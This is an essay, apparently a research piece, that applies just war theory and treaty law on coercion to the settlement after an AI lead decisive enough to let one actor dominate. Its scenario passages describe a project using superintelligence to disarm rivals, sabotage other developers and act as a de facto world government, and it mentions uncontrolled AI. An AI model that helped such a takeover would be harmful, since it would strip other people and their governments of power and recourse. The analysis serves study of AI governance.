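# What Legitimate Settlements After a Transformative AI Transition Might Look Like

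## What would have to be settled, and why wars are the comparison

Contests between states usually end in a settlement, an arrangement of power, property, redress and institutions that the parties agree on or the winner imposes. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to an unusually lopsided result, in which one state, company or coalition gets so far ahead that nobody else can resist it. No such transition has happened, so anyone thinking about how one should end has to borrow from older experience, mostly of wars. Wars raise a similar problem because a winner that could take nearly everything has to decide what to leave to others and whether to give them any reason to respect the result.

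Suppose a national AI project's systems do most of the research on their own successors. In March they are a few months ahead of the nearest rival's. By December they can break into any military network, design weapons that no other country understands and plan the factories to build them. Nobody has fired a shot, but the project's board now has to decide what happens next. It could publish its models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy, and let the rest of the world catch up. It could also hand control to elected politicians, offer its rivals a treaty, or keep control and dictate terms. Doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave everyone else subject to the board's discretion.

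### Terms and questions

Transformative AI is AI that changes economic and political life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People with very different views of AI can share that definition. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, predicted an impact greater than the industrial revolution's within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month, rejects the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. But the technologies it counts as "normal" include the internet and electricity, which changed almost everything without giving its first adopters control of the world.

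A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. This requires much more than having transformative technology. An actor with such a lead would still have the advantage even if it never threatened anyone, and the question of a settlement would still arise.

A settlement is legitimate if people morally ought to uphold it, and accepted if they believe in it or at least go along with it. A conquered population may go along with an occupier out of fear or exhaustion, and voters may hate a fair treaty because their leaders promised them more. Surveys can measure acceptance, but they can't show that a settlement is just. AI could widen the gap between legitimacy and acceptance, because a leading actor might have very good tools of persuasion, and popular support manufactured with those tools would be poor evidence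 that the actor deserved support.

The board in the example has three questions to settle. The first is who holds power from now on, meaning who controls the AI systems and who has a say over the people who control them. The second is who can claim reparations, meaning payment or other redress for a wrong. A rival may have a claim if the project sabotaged its data centres on the way to the lead. A farmer on another continent whom nobody wronged may still deserve part of the gains, but that would be benefit-sharing, which needs a different justification. The third is which institutions could bind the winner. An actor strong enough to dictate terms today could also break them later, so the other side has little reason to rely on its promise alone.

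### Why the endings of wars

When a war ends in a clear victory, one side can suddenly impose terms on the other and has to decide fairly quickly what to do about the loser's government, army, territory and debts. The board's position is similar. Wars also offer more material to study than any other kind of one-sided outcome. States have faced this situation many times and left treaties, occupation records, reparations accounts, and constitutions that did not all last. Political scientists have coded war endings for statistical work, and philosophers have developed a branch of just war theory, *jus post bellum*, about what justice requires when the fighting stops.

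Monopoly and colonial conquest are other possible comparisons. A monopolist, however, is still subject to a state. Colonial conquest may be a closer match in its imbalance of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a comparison between a nation with sole possession of superintelligence and the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But what followed those conquests is mostly useful as an example of what to avoid.

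The comparison with wars is imperfect. One party might gain a lead in AI without a battle, a surrender or an obvious wrong, and might need nothing from the losers afterwards.

### How a first project could come to govern the world

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, gives an argument for treating the board's problem as more than a thought experiment. The note is closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the tasks that people do.

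Whoever builds an AGI has to decide what the system should obey, and would probably write this down in a constitution or model specification. The document will be unclear in places, and somebody will want to change it. The obvious default is to give the project's governing board the final say on how to interpret and amend it. The board would then control the behaviour of the AGI and of any systems the project builds later.

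An intelligence explosion comes next, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. If it is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds), and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it quickly. Forethought gives examples, which it calls speculative, of what the project might then do: automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, seize resources in space, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project would be a de facto world government in the sense that it would decide what happens to the world and would give power back only if it chose to.

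The argument assumes that people can make such a system do what they want. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption divides two camps that otherwise expect much the same technology. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first actor to build superintelligence will control it and, through it, everyone else, while believers in the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will control it. If the second camp is right, no human wins and humans have nothing left to settle.

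In Forethought's account, even if control is achieved, the outcome still depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed matters because the same delay leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, three months behind, the gap is roughly the delay multiplied by the current rate of progress. If automated research made progress ten times faster, those three months would contain as much progress as two and a half years do now. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, goes further and holds that once AI systems do all the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close.

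That last step holds only if the follower cannot copy, steal or buy what the leader has, and only if the acceleration continues. If progress levels off, the follower in the example reaches the same level three months later. This is why scale, meaning how long the rapid progress lasts and how far it goes, is a separate condition. A short explosion gives the leader a temporary advantage, which becomes permanent only if the leader acts while it lasts.

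Concentration is about whether the project can manage without outsiders. A country that supplies essential parts for making chips could withhold them, or threaten war, and demand access to the model weights in return. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own state has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over. A single government faces no stronger power at home, though other countries can still threaten it. A consortium of governments would be hardest to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful adversaries outside.

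The point about companies may be overstated. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. Segal also describes the dispute of late 2025 and early 2026 in which the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk while the US military was using the company's model in operations in Iran. A state that punishes a supplier it still relies on clearly has power over it, but it is less certain that the state could take over a laboratory in time during a few months of very fast progress.

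### How large the leads are in late 2026

None of this yields a probability. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and says only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. The speed condition has come to seem more plausible over the year. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, that AI was already speeding up research, and that a runaway loop was possible. But a fast explosion gives one actor a decisive advantage only if that actor is ahead at the start or gets ahead during it.

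In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years and does not expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead. It is still very worried about concentrated power. It thinks that if the companies somehow manage to align their systems, a tiny group or a single person will control the only superintelligences in the world for some months, and that some of the options open to that group will amount to taking over. So the AI Futures Project disagrees with the dominance doctrine about the size of the lead but much less about how dangerous it is, because even a short lead may be enough for a takeover if it comes at the wrong time.

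Current leads are short, and between the top laboratories they are hard to see at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic's model was still ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. The next generation showed the same pattern. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. An actor that leads in one field and trails in another does not seem about to dominate the world, although software engineering and AI research may matter more than other fields if the aim is to automate AI development.

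The lag between proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is one measure of how long frontier capabilities stay exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached each open model's score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lags at release that Raschka lists for flagship models since 2024 range from 64 to 175 days, with no steady trend.

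Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models and so has an interest in reporting a small lag, but its figure is slightly larger than Epoch's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking between the best open model and the closed frontier. This matters because disabling an opponent's networks is one of the main ways a lead in AI could become a military advantage.

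These numbers are for publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a project approaching a decisive advantage would have good reasons to stop releasing anything. Public rankings could then show a close race for some time after one project had taken a large lead.

Computing power is also much less evenly spread than model quality. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. Chinese developers have still kept within a few months of the frontier. If AI systems come to do AI research themselves, the number a country can run may matter more than it does now, and Segal warns that rapid self-improvement could leave everyone else permanently behind the AI powers. The evidence from late 2026 is therefore fairly strong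 that nobody holds a decisive lead, but much weaker on whether anybody will gain one.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Another reason to doubt the whole picture would apply even if one laboratory were years ahead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

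They are also unconvinced that AI is close to automating its own development. They think most tests of that ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI does far worse on long, open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such findings go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

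The argument about institutions is more durable, but it applies to some of a leading actor's options more than others. Automating an economy or building an army of robots takes land, electricity, permits and the cooperation of many people, all of which slow the actor down. Breaking into a rival's command systems requires very little of this, and a government that has decided to do it will not wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which matters more for these narrower routes. If rivals can defend themselves with systems only a few months older than the attacker's, a quick disarming strike becomes much riskier.

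## What just war theory asks of victors

A board that has just gained control over everyone else needs to know what it may do with that control. The nearest body of moral thought is just war theory, developed over centuries by philosophers, theologians and lawyers. Its older parts cover the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and conduct during the fighting (*jus in bello*). In *The ethics of war*, Frowe (2021) identifies three central concerns in the newer part, on the aftermath of war (*jus post bellum*): restraining victors from wrongdoing, helping reconstruction and securing a lasting peace. These can conflict, because a victor that wants to rebuild a country thoroughly will usually have to govern it for a while, which gives the victor more chances to do wrong.

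### From Vitoria to the occupation of Iraq

Early writers saw a just war as a substitute for a court. Francisco de Vitoria, an early sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, thought a ruler could fight to right a wrong when no judge had authority over both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reduced all the just causes of war to one, "a wrong received". If war takes the place of a court, the winner should get only what a successful claimant would get, a remedy for the wrong.

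Lazar's *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum* quotes Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who published a treatise on war during the Thirty Years' War. Grotius held that a nation that knowingly fights an unjust war must make good all the losses it causes, and that its sovereign could take the subjects' property to pay. But he also thought that rulers making peace should drop punitive claims to land or goods, because otherwise the old causes of war would survive the treaty.

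In the next century the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel stated the limit on victors more clearly. *The responsibilities of victory* (Bellamy, 2008) recounts that Vattel allowed a ruler with a just cause to fight until obtaining justice and security. If the cause was doubtful, a ruler could aim only at a fair compromise and had to stop fighting as soon as the enemy agreed to one.

Immanuel Kant dismissed these jurists as "sorry comforters". *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay, begins with the rule that no peace treaty is valid if a party secretly reserves grounds for a future war. It then proposes republican governments and a federation of free states. Kant therefore thought a settlement had to end the war and also remove the causes of future ones.

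The subject stayed marginal for most of the next two centuries. Williams suggests in *Jus post Bellum* that this was because people thought starting a war needed a moral justification but stopping one did not. The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend began publishing on justice after war around 2000. Williams points out that this first wave of work came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although the troubled occupation brought the subject far more attention. Williams attributes the revival partly to the spread of human rights norms since 1945, which led people to expect more from a peace settlement than an end to the killing.

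### Orend's principles

Orend's list, in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, is a good place to start because most later writers build on it or argue with it.

Orend argues that the victor's main aim in a settlement should be to secure the rights whose violation justified the war, such as the right to life or a community's right to its territory. A state that fought to expel an invader may therefore insist on getting its land back, but it may not use its victory for revenge.

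Under the principles of proportionality and publicity, the settlement terms as a whole must be measured and reasonable, and the victor must announce them openly. This generally rules out insisting on unconditional surrender. Orend's reason is partly practical, since a vengeful settlement gives the losers a motive to fight again.

Discrimination means treating leaders, soldiers and civilians differently. A victor may impose burdens on a government that it may not impose on civilians, so it may not punish a country with sweeping economic sanctions.

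Punishment is due when the defeated state was a blatant aggressor. Its leaders should face fair, public, international trials. Soldiers who committed war crimes should face investigation too, and Orend includes soldiers on the winning side.

Compensation may include money from the defeated state. But a victor should generally not levy a poll tax on civilians, and it must leave the losers enough to start their own reconstruction.

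Rehabilitation is the most controversial item. A victor may disarm an aggressor, retrain its police and judges, and in extreme cases replace its political system, provided that the reforms are in proportion to how bad the regime was. Orend sets four conditions for forcible regime change:

- The war was just and the victor fought it properly.
- The old regime was illegitimate and so had forfeited its rights as a state.
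- The goal is a minimally just regime.
- The victor respects human rights and the laws of war during the transformation.

The victor's job is finished when local people run a stable and minimally just government without outside help, which Orend thinks takes eight to twelve years. The main examples are Germany and Japan after 1945.

If a party seriously breaks these rules, Orend thinks the others can at least demand new negotiations or binding arbitration. At most, they gain a just cause for returning to war, subject to all the usual tests for a just war. The losers of an AI race could not use war as a remedy against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage.

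Little international law covers postwar justice apart from the law of occupation and perhaps human rights treaties. In *Jus Post Bellum* (2007), Orend looks forward to a new Geneva Convention on the subject. The legal scholar Eric de Brabandere sees a basic problem with this approach and, in an extract published by Lawfare, quotes Orend's view that "the raw fact of victory does not of itself confer rights" and that only a victor in a just war has any. The rules for ending a war then depend on who was right to start it, which is usually what the two sides were fighting about.

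### Limits on victors, or duties to rebuild

Bellamy distinguishes minimalism, the view that just war principles only restrict what a victor may take, from maximalism, the view that they also oblige the victor to help. He warns that most writers move between the two.

Minimalists hold that a just victor may protect itself, recover what the enemy took and punish those responsible. It may occupy territory for these purposes, but it should not choose the country's form of government. Michael Walzer took roughly this position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He did not want victors simply to restore the prewar situation, because it had led to the war. He wanted the result to be more secure and less open to territorial expansion, so a victor may add reasonable precautions to what it restores. Bellamy treats these precautions as optional, so a state that has fought off an invader may also settle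 for its old border and withdraw.

Maximalists hold that victory creates duties to see that war criminals face trial, govern if the enemy's government has collapsed, and help rebuild the economy. Orend is hard to place because he lists reforms as permissible but also writes that a just war must aim at a more secure possession of rights, which sounds like an obligation. Walzer moved towards the maximalists after the invasion of Iraq, arguing that even an unjust victor has to keep the population safe and begin reconstruction.

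Bass's *Jus Post Bellum* combines the two positions, starting with a presumption against remaking a defeated country. A victor has no right to install a puppet government or to rebuild the economy for its own profit, and Bass criticises George W. Bush for reserving contracts in Iraq for countries that had joined the war. A better model is the French-led expedition to Ottoman Syria in 1860, after massacres of Christians there. Napoleon III had to formally declare that the Europeans would seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. When the French wanted to stay past their deadline, they had to call an international conference, which gave them three more months.

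Bass makes an exception for genocide, arguing that whoever defeats a genocidal regime has a duty to reconstruct the state. If an army stops a genocide but leaves the same people and institutions in place, the killing may start again. Bass also thinks an intervener that won't commit to reconstruction probably never had humanitarian aims.

Bellamy criticises both camps. Minimalists measure the peace against the cause of the war, so they have almost nothing to say about the peace after a war that had no just cause. Maximalists struggle to explain why every victor owes so much. A state that has exhausted itself fighting off an invader has no obvious duty to spend more lives and money on rebuilding the invader's country. During the Rwandan genocide, a poor neighbour that stopped the killing would have done right even if it could not have paid for reconstruction. Bellamy also worries that powerful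 states will present their own interests as a consensus about how everyone should live.

Bellamy prefers to judge the peace separately from the war and to make the victor's duties depend on what kind of war it fought. A state that fights in self-defence only has to observe the limits. A state that chooses a war to remove a tyrant also takes on the tasks it used to justify the war. This could extend naturally to AI. If a project tells the world that it has to win the race in order to cure diseases and keep everyone safe, it is hard to see why winning should release it from those promises.

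### Demanding less, and sharing the work

Larry May argues that because the object of a just war is a just and lasting peace, a victor should demand less than it is due, an attitude he calls by the Greek word *meionexia*. Suppose a victor has a valid claim to $100 billion in damages. Collecting all of it might bankrupt the loser's new government and bring back the politicians who started the war. The victor could ask for $40 billion instead, without conceding that the rest of its claim was invalid. Grotius advises dropping punitive claims in a treaty for similar reasons.

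However, a government that does this gives up claims that belong largely to families who lost relatives or homes, and they may not agree to give up 60% for the sake of a stable peace. Another of May's proposals could address their objection. As Fabre (2014) describes it in *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War*, May would have the many people connected to wartime wrongs, either because they were at fault or because they gained unjustly, all contribute to an international fund for rebuilding the damaged communities. The victor could then demand less from the loser without leaving victims to bear the whole difference.

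In Fabre's summary, James Pattison argues that the burden of rebuilding should fall on whoever can do it most effectively, whether or not they fought. This makes sense for the people who need help, since the victor may be poor, incompetent or hated. The best reply is that fault matters too. A country that has wrecked its neighbour's power stations owes the neighbour something that an equally rich bystander does not. Also, when a duty falls on everyone able to help, each of them can easily leave it to the others.

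These positions are compatible if one party pays for reconstruction and another carries it out. Lazar suggests something like this for unjust victors, who should perhaps bear the costs but "cannot be allowed the attendant power". Separating the two roles would matter a great deal after an AI transition, because the leading actor, with its automated engineers and factories, would probably be the best able to rebuild. A rule that chose the most effective rebuilder would then give more control to a party that already had too much.

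### Lazar's doubts and Fabre's answer

Lazar questions whether there should be a separate theory of justice after war. Wars cause so much wrongful harm that nobody could fully compensate for it, and Lazar thinks even the just side would owe a great deal. Someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm acts rightly but still owes the owner for the damage. An army that justifiably kills bystanders is in a similar position, on a far larger scale.

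Compensation may also send money to the wrong people. Lazar compares a rich landowner whose estate is in ruins with a slum-dweller whose shack an artillery shell flattened. The landowner has the larger claim, having lost more, but still has a house, while the slum-dweller may starve. The money usually comes from the wrong people too, because a state raises it from taxpayers, who include children and opponents of the war. Lazar would put need first and compensation a distant second.

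Lazar's main worry about punishment is that the victor can't impartially judge an enemy it has just fought. Lazar thinks only legitimate international institutions should punish aggression, and even then punishment may not be worth much delay in ending a war. If an enemy leader will surrender in exchange for an amnesty, Lazar doubts that punishing the leader would justify even one more innocent death.

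These arguments rest on a distinction between why a duty exists and what it requires. Two countries that have fought each other may have special duties because of what they did, but those duties need not be to calculate compensation for every wrong. They might do better to relieve suffering and prevent resentment, and outsiders may have to help. Lazar also notes that the usual theories assume that one side was just and that it won. If an unjust side wins, under these theories it would have to punish and fine itself.

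Fabre thinks these criticisms are overstated. Many theorists already worry about victors' justice and about reparations that fall on the poor, and a large literature defends international tribunals on grounds that Lazar would accept. Fabre agrees that a full theory must draw on other fields, including criminal law and distributive justice. But peace between countries that have just been killing each other's citizens differs from ordinary peace. The relationship between Britain and Germany was different in the first years after the Second World War than in 2014, even if nobody can say exactly when it changed.

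Fabre's own account starts from individual rights. A state has a just cause only if someone is violating fundamental human rights through lethal force, and the war must also be proportionate, necessary, likely enough to succeed and compatible with a durable, justified peace. What former enemies owe each other afterwards depends partly on whether they met such conditions. Lazar could reply that this explains only where the duties come from, and that relief and reassurance may still be the best way to fulfil them. That leaves a narrower disagreement, mostly about whether a victim's claim should ever come before that of a stranger in greater need, and on that question ordinary moral intuition favours Fabre's side.

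### A lead won without force

These theorists were writing about armies, so applying their principles to AI takes some interpretation. Orend's principles have very different implications for a project that wins by doing better research and never attacks anyone than for one that disables its rivals' data centres and military networks without a just cause.

| Principle | Lead won without force | Lead won by an unjust strike |
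|---|---|---|
| Vindication of rights | No violated right to restore | The losers' rights need restoring |
| Proportionality and publicity | Limit any terms the leader proposes | Limit the leader's terms and the losers' claims |
| Discrimination | Civilians keep their ordinary immunity | Also protects the leader's own civilians |
| Punishment | No basis | Falls on those who ordered the strike |
| Compensation | No basis | The leader owes it |
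| Rehabilitation | No basis | Applies, if at all, to the leader's institutions |

If the losers did no wrong, no just war principle entitles the victor to take anything from them. Falling behind in research is not an offence. The leader has suffered no wrong in Vitoria's sense, so it has nothing to recover and nobody to punish. It can't claim the costs of the race as damages, and without an aggression to answer, it has no grounds for reforming a rival's government. May's advice to demand less than one is due gives no guidance here, because the leader is due nothing.

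The limits on victors still apply after a peaceful AI race, since they rest on rights that the losers already had. Williams describes *jus post bellum* as a guide for moving from war, when states may restrict some human rights, back to peace, when all of them apply. A peaceful race never suspends those rights, so the leader has less freedom to impose terms than a state that has just won a defensive war.

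The winner of an AI transition would probably want, at a minimum, to forbid anyone else from building a comparable system. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *The Ethics of War II*, report that convention allows a state to disarm its enemy at the end of a just war, but that most commentators reject war merely to stop a regime from building up a threat. A winner that gained its position without a war falls under the second rule. Grotius likewise thought that general fear of a future threat did not justify an attack, and required the danger to be immediate.

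The leader could object that a rival's badly controlled superintelligence might kill everyone, and that by the time the danger was immediate it would be too late. This is a serious objection, and the traditional requirement that a threat be imminent may be too strict for a technology that moves this fast. But a right to defend people against one dangerous training run only covers stopping that run, if nothing gentler would work, and not governing the country where it was taking place.

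Under these principles, a peaceful winner may keep its models, its earnings from voluntary trade and the ordinary right to defend itself, but it gains no right to rule. The principles also give the losers no claim to a share of the gains, which is a large gap if those gains include most of the world's economy. Fabre considers a postwar world in which a few thousand lucky people have far more than millions of others. One might well deny that this is a just peace, but the argument would come from a theory of distributive justice, which applies whether or not there was a war.

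In one of Lazar's examples, four people on a beach see a child drowning. All of them have a duty to help, and the strongest swimmer goes in. A leading actor would be like an extraordinarily strong swimmer, able to carry out many rescues easily. That gives it a reason to help people in desperate need, but it doesn't establish that those people should have a say in how it uses its AI systems.

### A lead won by disabling rivals

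A strike changes who has a claim against whom. If a rival really had begun a lethal attack, the leader could respond and then apply Orend's principles as usual, disarming the attacker and seeking trials and limited compensation. On Lazar's view, the leader would still owe something to bystanders it harmed, for example if its cyberattack shut down a hospital.

The difficult part of that case is knowing when to stop. Vattel let a just victor pursue "a state of security", which in the eighteenth century might have meant a fortress or a border. With AI, it could mean preventing anyone from ever training a powerful model again. Begby and colleagues ask why a state that may disarm an enemy once may not do so again when the enemy rearms. A leader could repeat that argument every few months and end up with permanent control that nobody had justified as a whole.

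If the strike had no just cause, minimalists cannot judge the settlement by that cause, as they usually would. Bellamy finds that they can still insist on the law of occupation, which requires the victor to treat civilians humanely but does not settle self-determination or economic restitution. Bass adds that good conduct afterwards can't redeem an unjust war, though an aggressor that annexes territory is worse than one that withdraws. Walzer allows that the peace after an unjust war might still be just. A leader that wrongly disabled its rivals could then set up fair institutions. Their fairness might give people good reasons to uphold them, but it would not give the leader a right to stay in charge of them.

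The simplest rule is that an unjust victor may keep what it rightfully had before the attack, minus what it owes for the damage. Suppose the victor's closest rival was three months behind, and the attack set it back another nine. Three months of the victor's twelve-month lead came from research and nine from sabotage, so it has a claim to at most three months. It may keep its own models, but not captured chips, a ban on rebuilding that it imposed, or any concession the losers made because they could not defend themselves.

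Returning nine months of progress is much harder than returning a province. The leader might have to pause its own work, rebuild the data centres, or give its victims access to models as good as the ones they would have had. Handing over the weights of a dangerous system could also put third parties at risk. Lazar puts peace before exact rectification, which is persuasive here as long as the leader doesn't use it as an excuse to keep everything. The leader could compensate its victims with money, computing power or access to safer systems, while an outside body takes over decisions about the most dangerous ones. Bellamy gives this kind of oversight to international institutions such as the UN Security Council when a war was unjust or its justice is in dispute. It is unclear whether such a body could make a leading actor obey.

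In practice, the facts would probably be disputed. The leader would say that its rival was preparing an attack, the rival would deny it, and much of the evidence would be on computers that the leader had disabled. The best fit is Vattel's rule for doubtful causes, under which neither side may claim a victor's rights and both should accept a fair compromise. Bellamy calls the idea "a reasonable fiction", because modern states seldom admit that the other side may have a point. The leader would have even less reason to admit it, since its opponent could no longer punish it for refusing.

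## When the consent of the weaker side counts

Even if winning gives a leading actor no right to rule, the losers might seem to grant one by agreeing to its terms. Suppose the leader sends its closest rival a treaty requiring it to shut down its large training clusters and admit inspectors. In return, the rival gets a fifth of the leader's AI income and access to the leader's medical systems. The leader's board will settle all disputes, and the treaty has no end date. The covering letter contains no threat, but both governments know that the leader could disable the rival's air defences overnight, and the rival signs.

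The rival's signature is poor evidence that the terms are fair, because the rival would also have signed for a tenth of the income, or for nothing. It also does little to give the leader permission. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has chosen to do so, but the robber still has no right to the money.

### What treaty law counts as coercion

Until the twentieth century, lawyers generally treated agreements made under threat as binding. Grotius thought that a state could not in good conscience keep what it had extorted in an unjust war, but he did not consider the treaty invalid, as Rasmussen (2025) recounts in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued that if such promises did not bind, neither side would have a reason to negotiate, and they would fight until one destroyed the other.

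The older law made an exception for violence against negotiators. A state can agree only through people, so if someone terrorises them into signing, the state has not agreed. The exception is now Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A legal commentary, *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, gives the example of President Hacha of Czechoslovakia, who met Hitler at night in 1939. According to the French ambassador, Göring and Ribbentrop chased Hacha and his foreign minister around a table covered in documents and put pens in their hands. Hacha signed a treaty that made Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague, but under the older law a threat against the state would not have voided the treaty by itself.

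A leading actor that could read every official's private messages could blackmail negotiators. Blackmail is a threat against the person, so Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties should cover it. Very skilful persuasion is harder to challenge. The Convention lets a state withdraw its consent if the other side committed fraud, but not if an AI system won over its negotiator with true statements.

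Article 52 covers coercion of the state as a whole. It makes a treaty void if a party obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the principles of the UN Charter (FCDO 1980). The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Rasmussen argues that the treaty is void only if the force also led fairly directly to it. If two countries withdraw their armies and negotiate as equals years later, their agreement may be valid even though it would never have existed without the war.

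The imposed AI treaty might well be valid under Article 52. The International Court of Justice has held that a state's ability and willingness to use nuclear weapons is not always an unlawful threat. By the same reasoning, the mere ability to disable a rival's air defences may not be one either. If the leader had attacked first, the treaty's validity would depend largely on the kind of attack. Lawyers usually count a cyberattack as force when its effects resemble those of conventional weapons, so wrecking power stations would probably qualify but stealing model weights probably would not.

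Article 52 also leaves out economic and technological pressure. At the conference that adopted the Convention, the Soviet bloc and countries of the Global South wanted "force" to include it, and the industrialised democracies mostly refused. The delegates compromised on a separate, non-binding declaration that condemns military, political or economic pressure on a state to conclude a treaty (United Nations, 1969). The narrower rule is defensible for ordinary diplomacy, because states use economic advantages in most of their bargaining and a ban on all pressure would put many trade agreements in doubt. But it leaves a large gap for AI. A leader that ran much of the world's economy could cut a country off from the chips and AI systems its hospitals relied on until it signed, and Article 52 would not apply.

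Another gap is that the Convention covers only treaties between states, so it would not apply to a company's agreement with a government. A Just Security article discusses whether Article 52 covers a state that exploits an invasion by another state, as the United States arguably did when it sought a minerals deal from Ukraine. A leading actor could similarly offer protection against another country's AI attack in exchange for control over the victim's data centres.

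When Article 52 does apply, the whole treaty is void from the start. Years of acceptance don't make it valid, and the coerced state keeps its right to complain, whereas a state that discovers fraud and carries on regardless can lose that right. This rule can also hurt the weaker side, because no clause of a void treaty survives. In the example, the rival would lose its legal claim to a fifth of the income. A coerced state may therefore prefer to keep the bargain. In 1981 the US Justice Department advised that the agreements with Iran over the American hostages were probably void, but President Reagan honoured them anyway.

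A ruling is also hard to get. If the other party objects to a claim of coercion, the Convention gives the parties twelve months to find a solution and then provides for a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The Security Council could intervene, but the United States or China could veto any action if it were the leading actor.

Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements concluded since 1945 and found only three cases in which legal title to territory even arguably passed from a victim to an aggressor. No international body has declared any of the 55 void under Article 52. The small number of transfers is encouraging, but conquest has also become rarer for other reasons, and Rasmussen does not claim that the rule caused the pattern.

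The war in Ukraine has revived Burlamaqui's worry. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that making Ukraine's free consent depend on Russia's willingness to freeze the conflict prolongs the war, and that the law should change. Rasmussen answers this kind of objection by arguing that aggressors have less reason to attack if they can't turn conquests into legal title, and points out that the concessions to Russia in the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 did not prevent the full invasion. The deterrence argument is persuasive for ordinary states, which need others to recognise their borders and contracts, but much weaker for an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, which could manage without recognition. The rule might still have some influence earlier in an AI race, while every contender depends on allies and suppliers.

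### Terms imposed on an aggressor

Article 75 preserves treaty obligations that fall on an aggressor as a result of measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. Without it, a state could start a war, lose it, sign a disarmament treaty, wait for the victors to leave and then claim that the treaty was void under Article 52.

The exception in Article 75 depends on what both sides did. Rasmussen reads it as excluding terms that a defender obtained by using more force than self-defence allowed, so even the victim of an attack can end up with a void treaty. A leader that had repelled a real attack could probably require the attacker to accept inspections, but it could not use the exception against a country that had merely fallen behind in research.

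### Four tests of legitimacy

Whether a treaty is legally valid is separate from whether people morally ought to uphold it. Political philosophers commonly apply four tests to the moral question: actual consent, hypothetical consent, democratic authorisation and service to the people governed.

The imposed treaty fails the test of actual consent because the rival had no tolerable way to refuse. It would pass if the rival could have refused and still kept its own systems, its trade and its ability to defend itself. But this test is too demanding as a general rule. Hardly anyone has agreed to live under their own government, and the test would let one holdout block a ban on a training run that endangered everybody.

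Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to in fairer conditions. In the best-known version, people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position in society they will have. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this idea but reached different conclusions, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why in an appendix. Harsanyi's choosers maximise expected utility, and because they have an equal chance of being anyone, they pick the arrangement with the highest average well-being. Rawls's choosers follow the maximin rule and pick the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad.

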